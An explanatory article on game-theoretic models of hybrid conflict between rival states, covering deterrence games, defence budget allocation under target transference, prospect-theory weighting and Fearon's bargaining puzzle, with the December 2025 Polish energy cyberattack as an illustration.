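# Game-theoretic models of hybrid conflict between rival states

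## What hybrid conflict is and what a game-theoretic model contains

Hybrid conflict is hostile action between states that stays short of open war. It usually involves cyberattacks, sabotage, disinformation, economic pressure and proxies, such as criminal networks or militias, whose acts a state can disown. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and defence analysts use it to ask when one state will attack another in this way, and how the other can discourage it. Their models usually have two players. The challenger is a state that wants to change the status quo, and the defender is a state, or an alliance acting as one, that wants to preserve it.

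### Hybrid threats, the gray zone and the threshold

Definitions of hybrid conflict differ mainly in how much they include. The Dutch institute Clingendael defines it as "conflicts between states, largely below the legal level of armed conflict", in which states combine civilian and military means to pursue strategic goals. *Hybrid threats as a concept*, published by Hybrid CoE, a European centre in Helsinki that studies how to counter such threats, uses a wider definition that covers any planned and malicious activity that aims to undermine a state or an institution. It includes non-state groups among the perpetrators and places hybrid warfare at the far end of the same scale. Models of rival states need a narrower definition, in which a hybrid threat is a hostile act by a state, often combined with others and hard to attribute, that stays below the level of open armed conflict. The word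 "threat" can be confusing here, because in game theory it means an announcement of what a player will do later, whereas a hybrid threat may be an attack that has already happened.

The gray zone is the range of hostile action between ordinary peacetime rivalry and open war. Many writers use "gray zone" and "hybrid" as synonyms, but *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines hybrid threats as coordinated uses of violent and non-violent means. It treats a gray-zone strategy as closer to a permanent condition, in which one state coerces another for limited aims, often under some legal pretext, while remaining hard to detect or identify. *Conceptual Foundations* (MCDC, 2019), a note from a multinational defence project, instead separates hybrid threats from hybrid warfare, and names loose language as one of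 the main obstacles to clear thinking on the subject. *The Hybridisation of Conflict* (Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts, 2021) takes no position on these distinctions and uses a single umbrella term, because the acts it covers have enough in common to share a model. Whether acts can share a model is probably the right test for a modeller.

All these definitions imply a threshold, a level of harm or openness above which the defender would respond with armed force. NATO has never defined when hybrid activity amounts to an armed attack under its mutual defence clause (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*), so a challenger has to guess where the threshold lies. Balcaen and colleagues include this guess in their description of hybrid threats, in which the attacker tries to stay below the level it believes would trigger an armed response.

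An attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 illustrates the pattern. In freezing weather, intruders struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they damaged control equipment where the farms connect to the grid. The grid operator lost its remote link to the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heat plant, the intruders had been inside the network for a long time before they launched a wiper, a program that irreversibly destroys data. Security software blocked the wiper, and the heating stayed on.

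CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm* reports that the security company ESET blamed a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The European Union and the United Kingdom responded in July 2026, more than six months after the attempt to cut off heating to half a million people in midwinter. They accused a different service, the FSB, and announced coordinated sanctions, according to *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026).

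### Why the subject drew modellers

Few hybrid tactics are new. Clingendael points out that states have long used military posturing, propaganda and economic measures, but technology has extended their reach, while nuclear weapons and economic ties have made conventional war less attractive. Research on these tactics grew after 2014, when Russia intervened in Crimea and eastern Ukraine without declaring it, and used disinformation, cyberattacks and diplomatic coercion in the same campaign. Balcaen and colleagues describe that year as a tipping point, which also started a rise in NATO budgets. The increase raised the question of how much to spend on tanks and aircraft and how much on intelligence services and cyber specialists.

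Researchers would normally look for the answer in records of past attacks, but these are limited. Vonk and colleagues observe that governments mostly do not know what a rival wants in the gray zone, how it makes decisions or how it weighs benefits against drawbacks. Governments also cannot tell how much their own countermeasures change the rival's behaviour, partly because so many operations go undetected. Victims of cyberattacks are reluctant to disclose the damage. Balcaen and colleagues consider lists of attacks fairly easy to obtain, but they know of no comparable list of government responses and found no unclassified breakdown of NATO countries' spending against each kind of threat.

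Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because each side's choice depends on the other's. A power station may go unattacked because it is well defended or because nobody is interested in attacking it, and analysts cannot tell which from a count of attacks. Defences also divert attackers. Balcaen and colleagues model this as "target transference", in which effort against one kind of threat raises the probability that the challenger turns to another. An analyst who treated the rate of attack as fixed, like the rate of storms, would misjudge the value of a new defence.

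Game theory describes this sort of interdependence. It helps less with missing data, because the numbers in a game have to come from somebody's judgement when no measurements exist. However, a modeller can state those numbers openly, change them one at a time and see which of them affect the conclusion.

### A game with two moves

*Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player and a set of payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Most of the military applications in that review concern sensors and target tracking. Balcaen and colleagues start instead from the traditional deterrence game, and a very small version of it is enough to introduce the main ideas.

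The challenger moves first and either abstains or attacks. If it abstains, the status quo continues and both players receive 0. If it attacks, the defender sees the attack and either accepts the damage or retaliates. Acceptance gives the challenger 2 and the defender −1. Retaliation starts a costly fight, which leaves the challenger with −3 and the defender with −4. These numbers are illustrative, chosen so that the defender would rather tolerate this attack than fight over it, and the challenger gains from an attack only if no fight follows.

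Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move. Once an attack has happened, the defender accepts it because −1 is better than −4. The challenger can anticipate this, so it attacks, expecting 2 rather than the 0 it would get from abstaining. The defender therefore gets no benefit from its ability to hurt the challenger badly.

An obvious remedy is for the defender to announce beforehand that it will retaliate. Writing the game as a table of strategies helps show how much this would help. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation a player could face, including those that may never occur. Each cell gives the challenger's payoff first and the defender's second.

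| | Defender plans to accept | Defender plans to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger abstains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Challenger attacks | 2, −1 | −3, −4 |

A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Let u be the challenger's payoff and v the defender's. A pair of strategies (c, d) is an equilibrium if u(c, d) ≥ u(c′, d) for every other strategy c′ of the challenger, and v(c, d) ≥ v(c, d′) for every other strategy d′ of the defender.

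Two cells of the table pass this test. In one, the challenger attacks and the defender accepts, which is also the result of backward induction. In the other, at the top right, the challenger abstains and the defender plans to retaliate. The challenger has no reason to attack, because it would get −3 instead of 0. The defender has no reason to change its plan either, because the plan does not lower its payoff when there is no attack.

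That peaceful cell rests on a threat that the defender would not carry out, even though it looks like successful deterrence. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at one decision and contains everything that can follow from it. The requirement ensures that every threat would be worth carrying out if the time came. In the small game, the subgame after an attack consists of the defender's single choice, and retaliation gives it a payoff 3 lower than acceptance. The peaceful equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, and the only equilibrium left is attack followed by acceptance. Vonk and colleagues impose the same requirement on their model, but there the defender moves first and the attacker second, so the requirement rules out empty threats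 by the attacker.

Threatening to retaliate only with some probability does not make the threat credible. If the defender announces that it will retaliate with probability q, an attack is worth 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q to the challenger, so any q above 0.4 would deter the attack if the challenger believed the threat. But once the attack has happened, the defender still does better by accepting it than by retaliating with any positive probability.

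Belief can have a firmer basis when the defender has private information, which its rival knows only as a probability. Some defenders may prefer fighting to tolerating an attack. Game theorists call the private information that sets a player's payoffs its type, and here the defender is either resolute or hesitant. If the challenger puts the probability of a resolute defender at p, an attack is worth 2 − 5p, so the challenger abstains when p is above 0.4. This protects a hesitant defender too, but only until the first attack, because with only two types a single unanswered attack reveals that the defender is hesitant. Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) reports a similar concern among experts and diplomats, who warn that Europe's weak responses are reducing the alliance's ability to deter and encouraging the Kremlin to take more risks.

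How safe is it to assume that retaliation is the worse choice? Balcaen and colleagues give their defender the same decision but treat retaliation as a gamble. With probability ψ it fails or escalates, and the defender suffers a large loss r. Otherwise it succeeds and brings a gain i, for instance a reputation for toughness. If a is the payoff from accepting the attack, a defender that maximises its average payoff retaliates when

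ψr + (1 − ψ)i > a.

If a = −1 and r = −4, as in the small game, and success is worth 2, the left side becomes 2 − 6ψ, so retaliation is the better choice whenever ψ, the chance of failure, is below one half. Whether the threat is empty therefore depends on how often retaliation fails and how much a reputation is worth, and both are hard to know.

Balcaen and colleagues still expect restraint. They argue that leaders who feel they have lost a great deal may gamble to recover it, but that a single hybrid attack does too little damage to make them feel this way. They acknowledge that other researchers think small losses are enough to make leaders gamble. As evidence, they cite a long list of attacks since 2000 to which governments responded, at most, by imposing economic sanctions or expelling diplomats. This record fits their explanation, but it would look much the same if governments had held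 back because they were unsure whom to blame.

### Changing the numbers: denial and punishment

A defender that dislikes the outcome of the small game has to change the game's payoffs, and the deterrence literature describes two main ways to do this.

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail or to achieve little. Suppose a successful attack still gains the challenger 2, a failed one loses it 1, and the defences stop a share d of all attacks. An attack is then worth 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, so the challenger abstains once d exceeds two thirds. The software that blocked the wiper at the Polish heat plant is a defence of this kind, though it evidently did not deter the intruders from trying. Denial works whether or not the defender is willing to fight, but the defender has to spend in advance to stop attacks that may each do only modest harm. In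 the small game, perfect protection saves the defender at most 1, so the defender should not spend more than that on it.

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. In the small game, a heavier punishment does not deter better. If retaliation gives the challenger −30 instead of −3, the defender still prefers −1 to −4, so it still accepts the attack. To make its threat credible, the defender has to change its own payoffs. If it finds a form of retaliation that gives it −0.5 instead of −4, it will retaliate, and the original −3 is enough to deter the challenger. Alternatively, a government can commit itself so publicly that tolerating an attack lowers its payoff to −5. It will then fight if attacked, and a challenger that understands this will not attack. The danger is that the challenger fails to understand it and attacks, which leads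 to a fight.

Vonk and colleagues stress perception because of such misunderstandings. Following earlier work on deterrence, they say a threat should be clear, proportionate to its purpose and credible, and they argue that hybrid conflict makes all three harder to achieve. They would also add reassurance, shared norms and economic ties to the defender's tools. In the small game, these additions raise the challenger's payoff from abstaining, and would have to raise it from 0 to above 2 to prevent the attack on their own. Balcaen and colleagues assume denial when they model defence against hybrid threats, reasoning that the attacker designs such threats to do harm without provoking an armed response.

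### Fearon's puzzle

The last branch of the game ends in a fight in which both sides lose something. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight such wars, when there should be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, have equal chances of winning a war over it, and would each lose 20 in the fighting. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from war. Both are better off with any division of the territory that gives each of them more than 30, so either state's share can be anywhere between 30 and 70. The width of that range, 40, equals their combined losses from fighting.

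So one side's hope of gain is not enough to explain a war. An explanation must also show what kept the two states from a bargain, and Fearon finds two convincing answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to exaggerate both, so talking does not reliably resolve their disagreement. They may also face a commitment problem, in which at least one of them would have a reason to break the agreement later. Fearon considers a third explanation, a dispute over something indivisible, logically sound but less persuasive, because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue.

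The puzzle also applies to hybrid conflict, but less strongly, because both sides gain little by settling when hostilities do little damage. If each state in the example stood to lose 1 instead of 20, the range of possible bargains would shrink from 40 to 2. The commitment problem is probably worse than in open war, however, because a state that promises to stop covert attacks can resume them and deny it.

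### What the small game leaves out

The small game has one kind of attack, one round, a known attacker and payoffs that everyone knows. Hybrid conflict differs in all four respects.

A challenger has many instruments, and even five would turn the single attack branch into 31 possible combinations. The defender can also respond in several domains. Open war between major states is rare, but hybrid attacks go on all the time, and losses that are tolerable individually add up. In the small game, the defender loses as much by accepting four attacks as by retaliating once. Balcaen and colleagues suggest that a government may overlook the total if it compares its position only with the period just before the latest attack.

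Attribution is doubtful, so a defender ready to retaliate may not know against whom. The effects are also largely unknown, which affects every payoff in the table. On the same December day in Poland, intruders shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system of a smaller heat plant that serves about 50,000 people. Its operators blamed a contractor's error and restored service before customers lost heat, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the investigation that followed took more than three months. Estimates of the damage from the December campaign could not have included the shutdown until investigators recognised it as an attack.

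## Building the basic game between a defender and a challenger

In the small game, the challenger had only one kind of attack, and the defender could do nothing until it happened. Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts change both features in *A Game-theoretic Analysis of Hybrid Threats* (2022), which they describe as the first game-theoretic treatment of this kind of rivalry. The defender moves first and decides how much to spend on protection against a conventional attack, made with ordinary armed forces, and how much against a hybrid one. The challenger then chooses between the two. The model is therefore mainly about budgets, and about what a government gains by preparing for a conventional attack when its rival can choose a hybrid one.

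### Spending first, attack second

*The Hybridisation of Conflict*, by the same authors, uses a simplified version of the model that is enough to follow the argument. The defender chooses θC, the probability that a conventional attack would fail, as the challenger sees it, and θH, the same probability for a hybrid attack. These choices cost the defender D(θC) and D(θH). Both costs rise at an increasing rate, so raising either probability from 0.8 to 0.9 costs more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. Spending against hybrid threats goes to intelligence services, cyber specialists and the detection of disinformation. The challenger observes these defences and then attacks, by conventional means with probability pC or by hybrid means with probability pH.

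Four outcomes are possible, and each has a letter for the defender's loss.

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | A | F |
| Hybrid attack | a | f |

The defender's losses are assumed to follow the order A > F > a > f. The important part is F > a, which means that the defender loses more even from a war it wins than from a hybrid attack that succeeds. A hybrid attack could do severe damage, for instance by disabling vital infrastructure, but the assumption is that the challenger normally holds back to stay below the threshold.

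The defender tries to minimise its total cost, which is the price of its defences plus the average loss from attacks:

D(θC) + D(θH) + pC[θC·F + (1 − θC)·A] + pH[θH·f + (1 − θH)·a].

If pC and pH were fixed, this would be ordinary risk management. The defender would raise θC until a further small increase cost as much as it saved, which is pC(A − F) per unit, and would do the same for θH, where the saving is pH(a − f). But the model includes the target transference described earlier, so the challenger reacts to a rise in θC by increasing pH, and to a rise in θH by increasing pC. The added losses in one domain offset part of what the defender saves in the other.

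None of the four outcomes is peace, because the challenger cannot choose to abstain, as it could in the small game. The defender can influence only which attack comes and how well it goes. This suits a situation in which hybrid attacks go on all the time, but the model cannot show a defender deterring both kinds of attack at once unless somebody adds the option to abstain.

### Why strong conventional defence moves the attack

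Suppose the challenger's payoff is 100 from a successful invasion and −200 from a failed one. For a hybrid attack, the payoffs are 5 and −1. The challenger's expected payoff is then 100 − 300θC from an invasion and 5 − 6θH from a hybrid attack.

Suppose the hybrid defences stop 30% of attacks, so that a hybrid attack is worth 3.2 to the challenger. If an invasion would fail only 20% of the time, it is worth 40, and the challenger invades. Once the chance of failure passes about 32%, the invasion is worth less than 3.2, and the challenger turns to hybrid means. Conventional spending beyond that point does not affect its choice. Raising the chance of failure from 40% to 90% makes an invasion even less attractive, but the hybrid attack is still worth 3.2. To make the hybrid attack unprofitable, the defender would have to stop more than five sixths of such attacks, which is at the expensive end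 of the cost curve.

In this example the challenger switches abruptly. In the paper's model, the probabilities change smoothly, which is more realistic if the challenger has only a rough idea of its chances.

Under the assumed order of losses, the defender benefits when the challenger shifts from invasion to hybrid attack. Since a is smaller than F, the defender loses less from a hybrid attack that succeeds than from an invasion that it repels. Substitution in the other direction is more dangerous. If θC is 0.32, an invasion is worth 4 to the challenger, and a hybrid attack is worth more than that only while θH is below one sixth. If the defender improves its hybrid defences beyond that point and leaves its army as it is, the challenger invades. Improving hybrid defences is safe in this example only when θC is above one third, because invading would then leave the challenger worse off regardless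 of θH. The case for moving money from tanks to cyber specialists therefore depends on already having enough tanks, and the model does not show how many are needed.

Economists had studied how unevenly a defender should split its budget before anyone applied the problem to hybrid threats. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analysed a defender that divides scarce resources among several sites against a strategic adversary. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, consider two sites and an attacker that strikes wherever the defender's expected loss is larger, so the defender does best to make the two expected losses equal if its budget allows.

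The arithmetic is short if spending x on a site leaves an attack with a chance of success of e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. For losses L₁ and L₂ and a total budget B, the expected losses are equal when

x₁ = ½[B + ln(L₁/L₂)].

With losses of 1,000 and 20 and a budget of 6, the first site gets 4.96 and the second 1.04, which makes the expected loss about 7 at either site. The first site gets 83% of the money, and it would get all of it with any budget below 3.9. A budget that strongly favours conventional defence is therefore not by itself evidence of bad judgement. This result assumes an attacker that wants to do as much harm as possible. A challenger that fears war for its own sake would leave the first site alone even with less protection there, so the defender could move money to the second.

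Powell also considers spending that protects all sites at once, such as intelligence. Balcaen and his co-authors include no such spending, because each defence in their model works against one kind of attack. In practice, an intelligence service that watches a rival's army can probably learn something about the rival's hackers too. Dividing the budget more finely, among cyber defence, energy security and other domains, requires a larger model, which a later section covers.

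### The claim of economic exhaustion

*A Game-theoretic Analysis of Hybrid Threats* predicts a peaceful stalemate when the two sides have only conventional and nuclear forces, since neither can profit from attacking. Adding hybrid threats to the model gradually shifts the balance of power towards the challenger. Balcaen develops the economic side of this claim in his doctoral thesis, also titled *The Hybridisation of Conflict* (2021).

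Balcaen's argument starts with the fear of war. The challenger holds large exercises and probes NATO's borders, and the defender responds by keeping its conventional forces strong. This makes invasion even less promising for the challenger, so hybrid attacks become more likely. Because these attacks cost little to launch and a great deal to prevent, the defender must choose between paying for protection in every domain and accepting mounting losses. Balcaen observes that states with money to spare, such as the United States, raise their security spending at the expense of other goods, while states without it still prioritise conventional deterrence and have little left for hybrid defence.

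The figures offered for this imbalance are rough. *The Hybridisation of Conflict* cites a price of $10 an hour for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer system with traffic until it stops responding, and an estimate that an outage costs a small or medium-sized country $5,600 a minute. That is $336,000 an hour, more than 30,000 times the price of the attack, though it seems low for a country and would be easier to believe for a company. The exhaustion claim, however, requires comparing the price of an attack with the price of preventing one, rather than with the damage a successful attack does, and the article gives no figure for prevention.

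The amount a careful defender can lose in this way is also limited. It will stop paying for protection when the next euro prevents less than a euro of damage, so its total bill cannot exceed the damage it would suffer with no protection. Hybrid attacks can therefore exhaust it only if that damage adds up to a very large sum or if it spends more than the threat justifies. Balcaen warns of the second possibility because governments know too little about hybrid attacks to judge how much defence is enough. They may fall into what he calls "addition warfare", adding one defence after another until they have over-secured the state. To avoid this, he proposes comparing the cost of stopping one more attack of each kind with the harm that attack would do.

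The claim largely leaves out that the challenger also has to spend money. A hybrid attack may be cheap, but the forces and exercises that keep the defender worried about invasion are not cheap.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Balcaen and Siman (2022) applied the argument to NATO in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. They supported higher defence budgets, but warned that conventional forces could absorb too much of the increase. They noted that provoking an opponent into an arms race could itself be a form of economic warfare, as in the Cold War. They also wrote that sanctions on Russia had contributed to higher energy prices and inflation, which hurt poorer households most, and that the resulting discontent could make disinformation and support for radical parties more effective. In the model's terms, a response to conventional aggression had reduced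 θH. The model leaves out this effect because it treats the defender's investments in the two failure probabilities as separate.

### Prospect theory and the fear of war

So far the defender has multiplied each loss by its true probability. In *Prospect theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky argued that people do not choose in this way. They proposed a theory in which a person replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p), and each outcome x with a subjective value v(x) measured from a reference point. The person then picks the option with the highest total:

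V = Σ π(pᵢ)·v(xᵢ).

*The Hybridisation of Conflict* applies both replacements to the defender. The weighting function matters most for the result because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and in this game war is improbable while hybrid attacks are almost constant.

The article contains no numerical example, but Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated a formula that makes one possible. For losses, the weight is

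w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69.

Suppose that in a given year war has a probability of 0.01 and would cause the defender a loss of 1,000, while a damaging hybrid attack has a probability of 0.9 and would cause a loss of 20.

| | War | Hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 1,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 18 |
| Decision weight | 0.040 | 0.775 |
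| Weighted loss | about 40 | 15.5 |

Hybrid attack has the larger expected loss, but after the probabilities are weighted, war looks more than twice as bad, so the defender's priorities reverse. The same formula also illustrates the article's point that people will pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a large one by the same amount. Cutting the probability of war from 0.01 to zero lowers its weight by 0.040, while cutting the probability of a hybrid attack from 0.9 to 0.89 lowers its weight by only about 0.013.

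The paper adds that images of conventional war come easily to mind, which makes war seem even more likely, and that a challenger can exploit this by displaying its forces. One of its examples is the build-up of more than 100,000 Russian troops in Crimea and near the Ukrainian border in April 2021. Russia invaded ten months later. An analyst who had dismissed the build-up as an attempt to frighten the West would have made a serious mistake. It is hard to say that a defender overweights the probability of war when nobody knows what that probability is.

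#### The value function pulls the other way

The value function, in the version of the article reprinted in *Economics of Conflict and Terrorism* (2022), is

V(Δ) = Δ^β for gains, and V(Δ) = −α(−Δ)^β for losses.

Here Δ is the change from the reference point, normally the status quo. The number α measures loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and β sets the curvature. The paper concludes that α and β both magnify the loss from a conventional defeat and so strengthen the defender's preference for conventional deterrence.

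The standard estimates do not support this. Tversky and Kahneman found a median α of 2.25 and a median β of 0.88. Loss aversion multiplies both losses in the example by 2.25, so it does not affect which is larger. Because β is below 1, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. The loss from war is 50 times the loss from a hybrid attack in the example, but it feels only about 31 times as bad. With the value function included, the weighted losses become about 39 for war and 24 for a hybrid attack. The weighted loss from war is still larger, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.6, so the value function weakens the reversal that the weighting function produces.

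If everything else in the example stays the same, the reversal also requires the loss from war to be between about 590 and 1,800. Below that range, the defender puts hybrid attack first even with both distortions. Above it, war also has the larger expected loss, so even an unbiased defender would put war first. For a country that fears a nuclear exchange, the range above 1,800 is surely the relevant one.

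The weight of 0.040 is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students who chose between sums of no more than $400 and received a flat fee whatever they chose. The two researchers considered the formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, a range that excludes the 0.01 in the example. Their own data at 0.01 vary a good deal. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a certain loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, which implies weights of 0.015 and 0.035. The priorities reverse only with the higher weight, which makes the weighted loss from war 35. The lower weight makes it 15, just under the 15.5 for hybrid attack.

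#### Does the bias survive a strategic opponent?

*The Hybridisation of Conflict* bases its argument on the shapes of the two functions and does not solve the game again with distorted probabilities. Abdallah, Cason and colleagues (2021) provide better support for the general idea in *The Effect of Behavioral Probability Weighting in a Simultaneous Multi-Target Attacker-Defender Game*. In their model, an attacker and a defender simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several targets, and the chance that a target falls depends on how much each spends on it. They computed equilibria for a defender that misjudges these chances, using a different weighting formula with a similar shape. The biased defender spent too much on the most valuable targets and too little on the least valuable, which could increase its true expected loss.

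This suggests that the bias persists when an opponent adapts to it. However, the result applies only loosely to hybrid conflict. Their proof that an equilibrium exists covers attacks with less than about a 0.37 chance of success, and a well-designed hybrid attack should succeed more often than that. Their defender also misjudges whether an attack will succeed, while the defender in the hybrid model misjudges whether an attack will happen.

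### The retaliation stage

The version with prospect theory ends with the gamble from the first section, in which the defender either accepts a successful hybrid attack (a) or retaliates, with probability ψ of failure (r) and otherwise success (i). These letters stand for payoffs, so losses are negative, and the assumed order is i > 0 > a > r. Instead of comparing average payoffs, the authors now use prospect theory. They conclude that the defender will hold back, because it sees the choice as follows:

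V(ψr + (1 − ψ)i) < 0 < V(a).

This inequality conflicts with the rest of the model. If a is a loss measured from the status quo, the value function makes V(a) negative, so it cannot be greater than zero. The article attributes the positive value to "the certain benefits from continuous cooperation", which implies a lower reference point, such as a complete breakdown in relations. Compared with that lower point, a small loss could still feel like a gain, and governments may well think this way. But the article used the status quo as the reference point when it ranked the threats, and the model gives no reason for the defender to change it after an attack.

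The left half has problems too. It applies the value function to the average result of retaliation and leaves out the weighting function, whereas prospect theory values each result separately and then weights it. It also assumes that retaliation produces a loss on average. With the earlier payoffs of r = −4 and i = 2, that is true only if retaliation fails more than a third of the time.

When the status quo is the reference point, prospect theory often predicts retaliation rather than restraint. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people seek risk when the alternative is a sure loss, and accepting an attack is a sure loss. Suppose acceptance costs 20, while retaliation has an even chance of restoring the status quo or costing 40. Both options cost 20 on average. Under the 1992 estimates, however, acceptance feels like a loss of 31 and retaliation like a loss of 26, so the defender retaliates.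 It would do so even if failure cost 49, although retaliation would then be clearly worse on average. The challenger is expected to behave in the same way. It is described as a state that is dissatisfied with the status quo, sees itself as already losing, and therefore takes risks that a contented state would avoid.

The value function does not support their reason for exempting the defender, which is that its loss from a single attack is too small to provoke a gamble. The function is steepest close to zero, so a small loss hurts more per unit than a large one. For the exemption to hold, the defender would have to disregard small losses altogether, which is believable for one false news story but less so for an attempt to cut off heating in midwinter.

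Fear of escalation would have supported their conclusion better, and they already mention it as a risk of retaliation. Suppose acceptance still means a loss of 20, while retaliation restores the status quo with probability 0.99 but leads to a war with a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.01. Retaliation is better on average, with an expected loss of 10. But to a defender with the 1992 weights, retaliation feels like a loss of 39 and acceptance like a loss of 31, so it holds back. This fits what Tversky and Kahneman observed among their students, who avoided risk in 80% of choices with small probabilities of loss and sought it in 87% of those with probabilities of one half or more. Prospect theory can therefore explain why governments tolerate hybrid attacks if they think retaliation carries a small chance of disaster. If they think it has a substantial chance of an ordinary failure, the theory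 predicts that they will retaliate.

### Treating a state as one decision-maker

The analysis above treats the defender as a single person with one set of payoffs and one way of misjudging probabilities. The paper states this assumption openly and leaves out the effects of group discussion as a complication. The simplification is convenient in any game between states, but it matters more here because the evidence for prospect theory comes largely from individuals, while the model applies the theory to governments.

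*No Substitute for Experience* (2017), an article on presidents and their advisers, notes that groups make most foreign policy decisions and that researchers know little about how individual members' biases combine. Discussion might cancel out individuals' errors or reinforce them. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested which happens in three large group experiments, studying biases that included risk-taking in the face of losses. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), co-author Carly Wayne says that groups may be just as likely as individuals to reach hawkish decisions. Kertzer adds that deliberation is unlikely to reduce people's willingness to take risks after a disappointment.

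These results make it more reasonable to model a cabinet as one biased person, but they do not support the conclusion about restraint, because the bias that discussion does not remove is the one that favours retaliation after a loss.

The model allows the defender to be NATO as a whole, with a single θH, but an alliance is harder to reduce to one player. In a later article, *Sharing the Burden of Hybrid Threats*, Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts (2023) argue that measures against hybrid threats mainly benefit the country that takes them, or benefit its allies only in part. Nuclear deterrence protects every member at once, but a country that secures its hospitals against hackers does much less for its neighbours. Balcaen's thesis adds that such protection follows a weakest-link rule, under which the least protected member determines the safety of the whole alliance. If two allies each stop 80% of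 attacks and a third stops 30%, a challenger can target the third, so a planner who relied on the average of 63% would overestimate the alliance's protection. The third ally may still prefer to spend its money on something else, and a model with one defender cannot represent that disagreement.

### The evidence from budgets

If defenders overrate the danger of war, they would tend to overspend on conventional forces relative to hybrid defence. *The Hybridisation of Conflict* looks for signs of this in the US Department of Defense's budget requests from 2015 to 2021. Requests for major land, air and naval equipment rose until 2020 and fell slightly in 2021. Requests for nuclear modernisation grew from $14 billion in 2020 to $28.9 billion in 2021. Requests for space and cyber capabilities also rose, although the cyber figures for 2018 and 2019 are missing.

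The paper calls its analysis coarse for three reasons. The United States has aims beyond defending the status quo, so its budget does not show how a pure defender would behave. Budget figures measure what a government spends but not how much protection it gets. And military budgets exclude spending by civilian ministries and international centres, which do much of the work against hybrid threats.

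A more basic difficulty is that the prediction is about a biased defender misallocating its money, and the authors have no estimate of the correct allocation. Spending rose in nearly every category, which could be the result of a biased defender with a growing budget, an unbiased defender with a growing budget, or a department that shares out each increase among its existing branches. The data do show that the United States was not dismantling its conventional forces to pay for hybrid defence, and the authors conclude no more than that.

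Experience elsewhere in NATO fits the theory less well. Balcaen and Siman report that before 2022 several allies failed to expand their heavy artillery, mechanised infantry and tanks, and some did not even maintain them, despite a promise in 2014 to raise defence spending. They attribute this partly to the belief that war between states was remote. If governments habitually overweighted a small probability of war, they should have protected these forces first. Prospect theory could explain this, because people judge probabilities close to zero erratically and may either dismiss or exaggerate a remote danger. But the theory is then consistent with both neglect and overspending, and a planner would need to know which error a particular government is making before using the model to correct it.

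## Adding options between peace and war

In the models so far, only the challenger used hybrid attacks, and the defender could protect itself, accept the damage or risk a fight. But defenders also act below the level of war. They impose sanctions, break into a rival's networks, arm its enemies and occasionally bomb a single building. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, calls this hassling, costly coercion short of war that a state uses to weaken a rival or undo its gains. When a model includes hassling as an option between peace and war, some of the best-known results about which states fight no longer hold.

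### What settlement-or-war models leave out

In Fearon's model, two states either divide the territory peacefully or fight over it, and most later models of crisis bargaining kept those two outcomes. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) describes them as a bargain that wastes nothing and a war that settles the dispute. Hybrid conflict fits neither description because it is wasteful and settles very little. A model with only these two outcomes has to treat a year of sabotage and sanctions either as peace, which ignores the damage, or as war, which ends the game at the first attack.

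The omission matters because a state's ability to hassle often has the same source as its ability to fight. A government that has secretly found flaws in a rival's air defence software could exploit them in an invasion or in a single raid. The secret makes both options more attractive, so knowing that a state is strong in war is no longer enough to predict that it will choose war.

### Slowing a rival's rise

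Schram first used hassling to explain how states avoid preventive war, which a declining state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Preventive war is a case of the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know the rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength will be worthless once power has shifted.

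*Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) gives a condition for such a war. Suppose, for example, that two states share a resource that yields 1 a year, and each values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything, and each side loses 0.5 by fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.4 from next year on.

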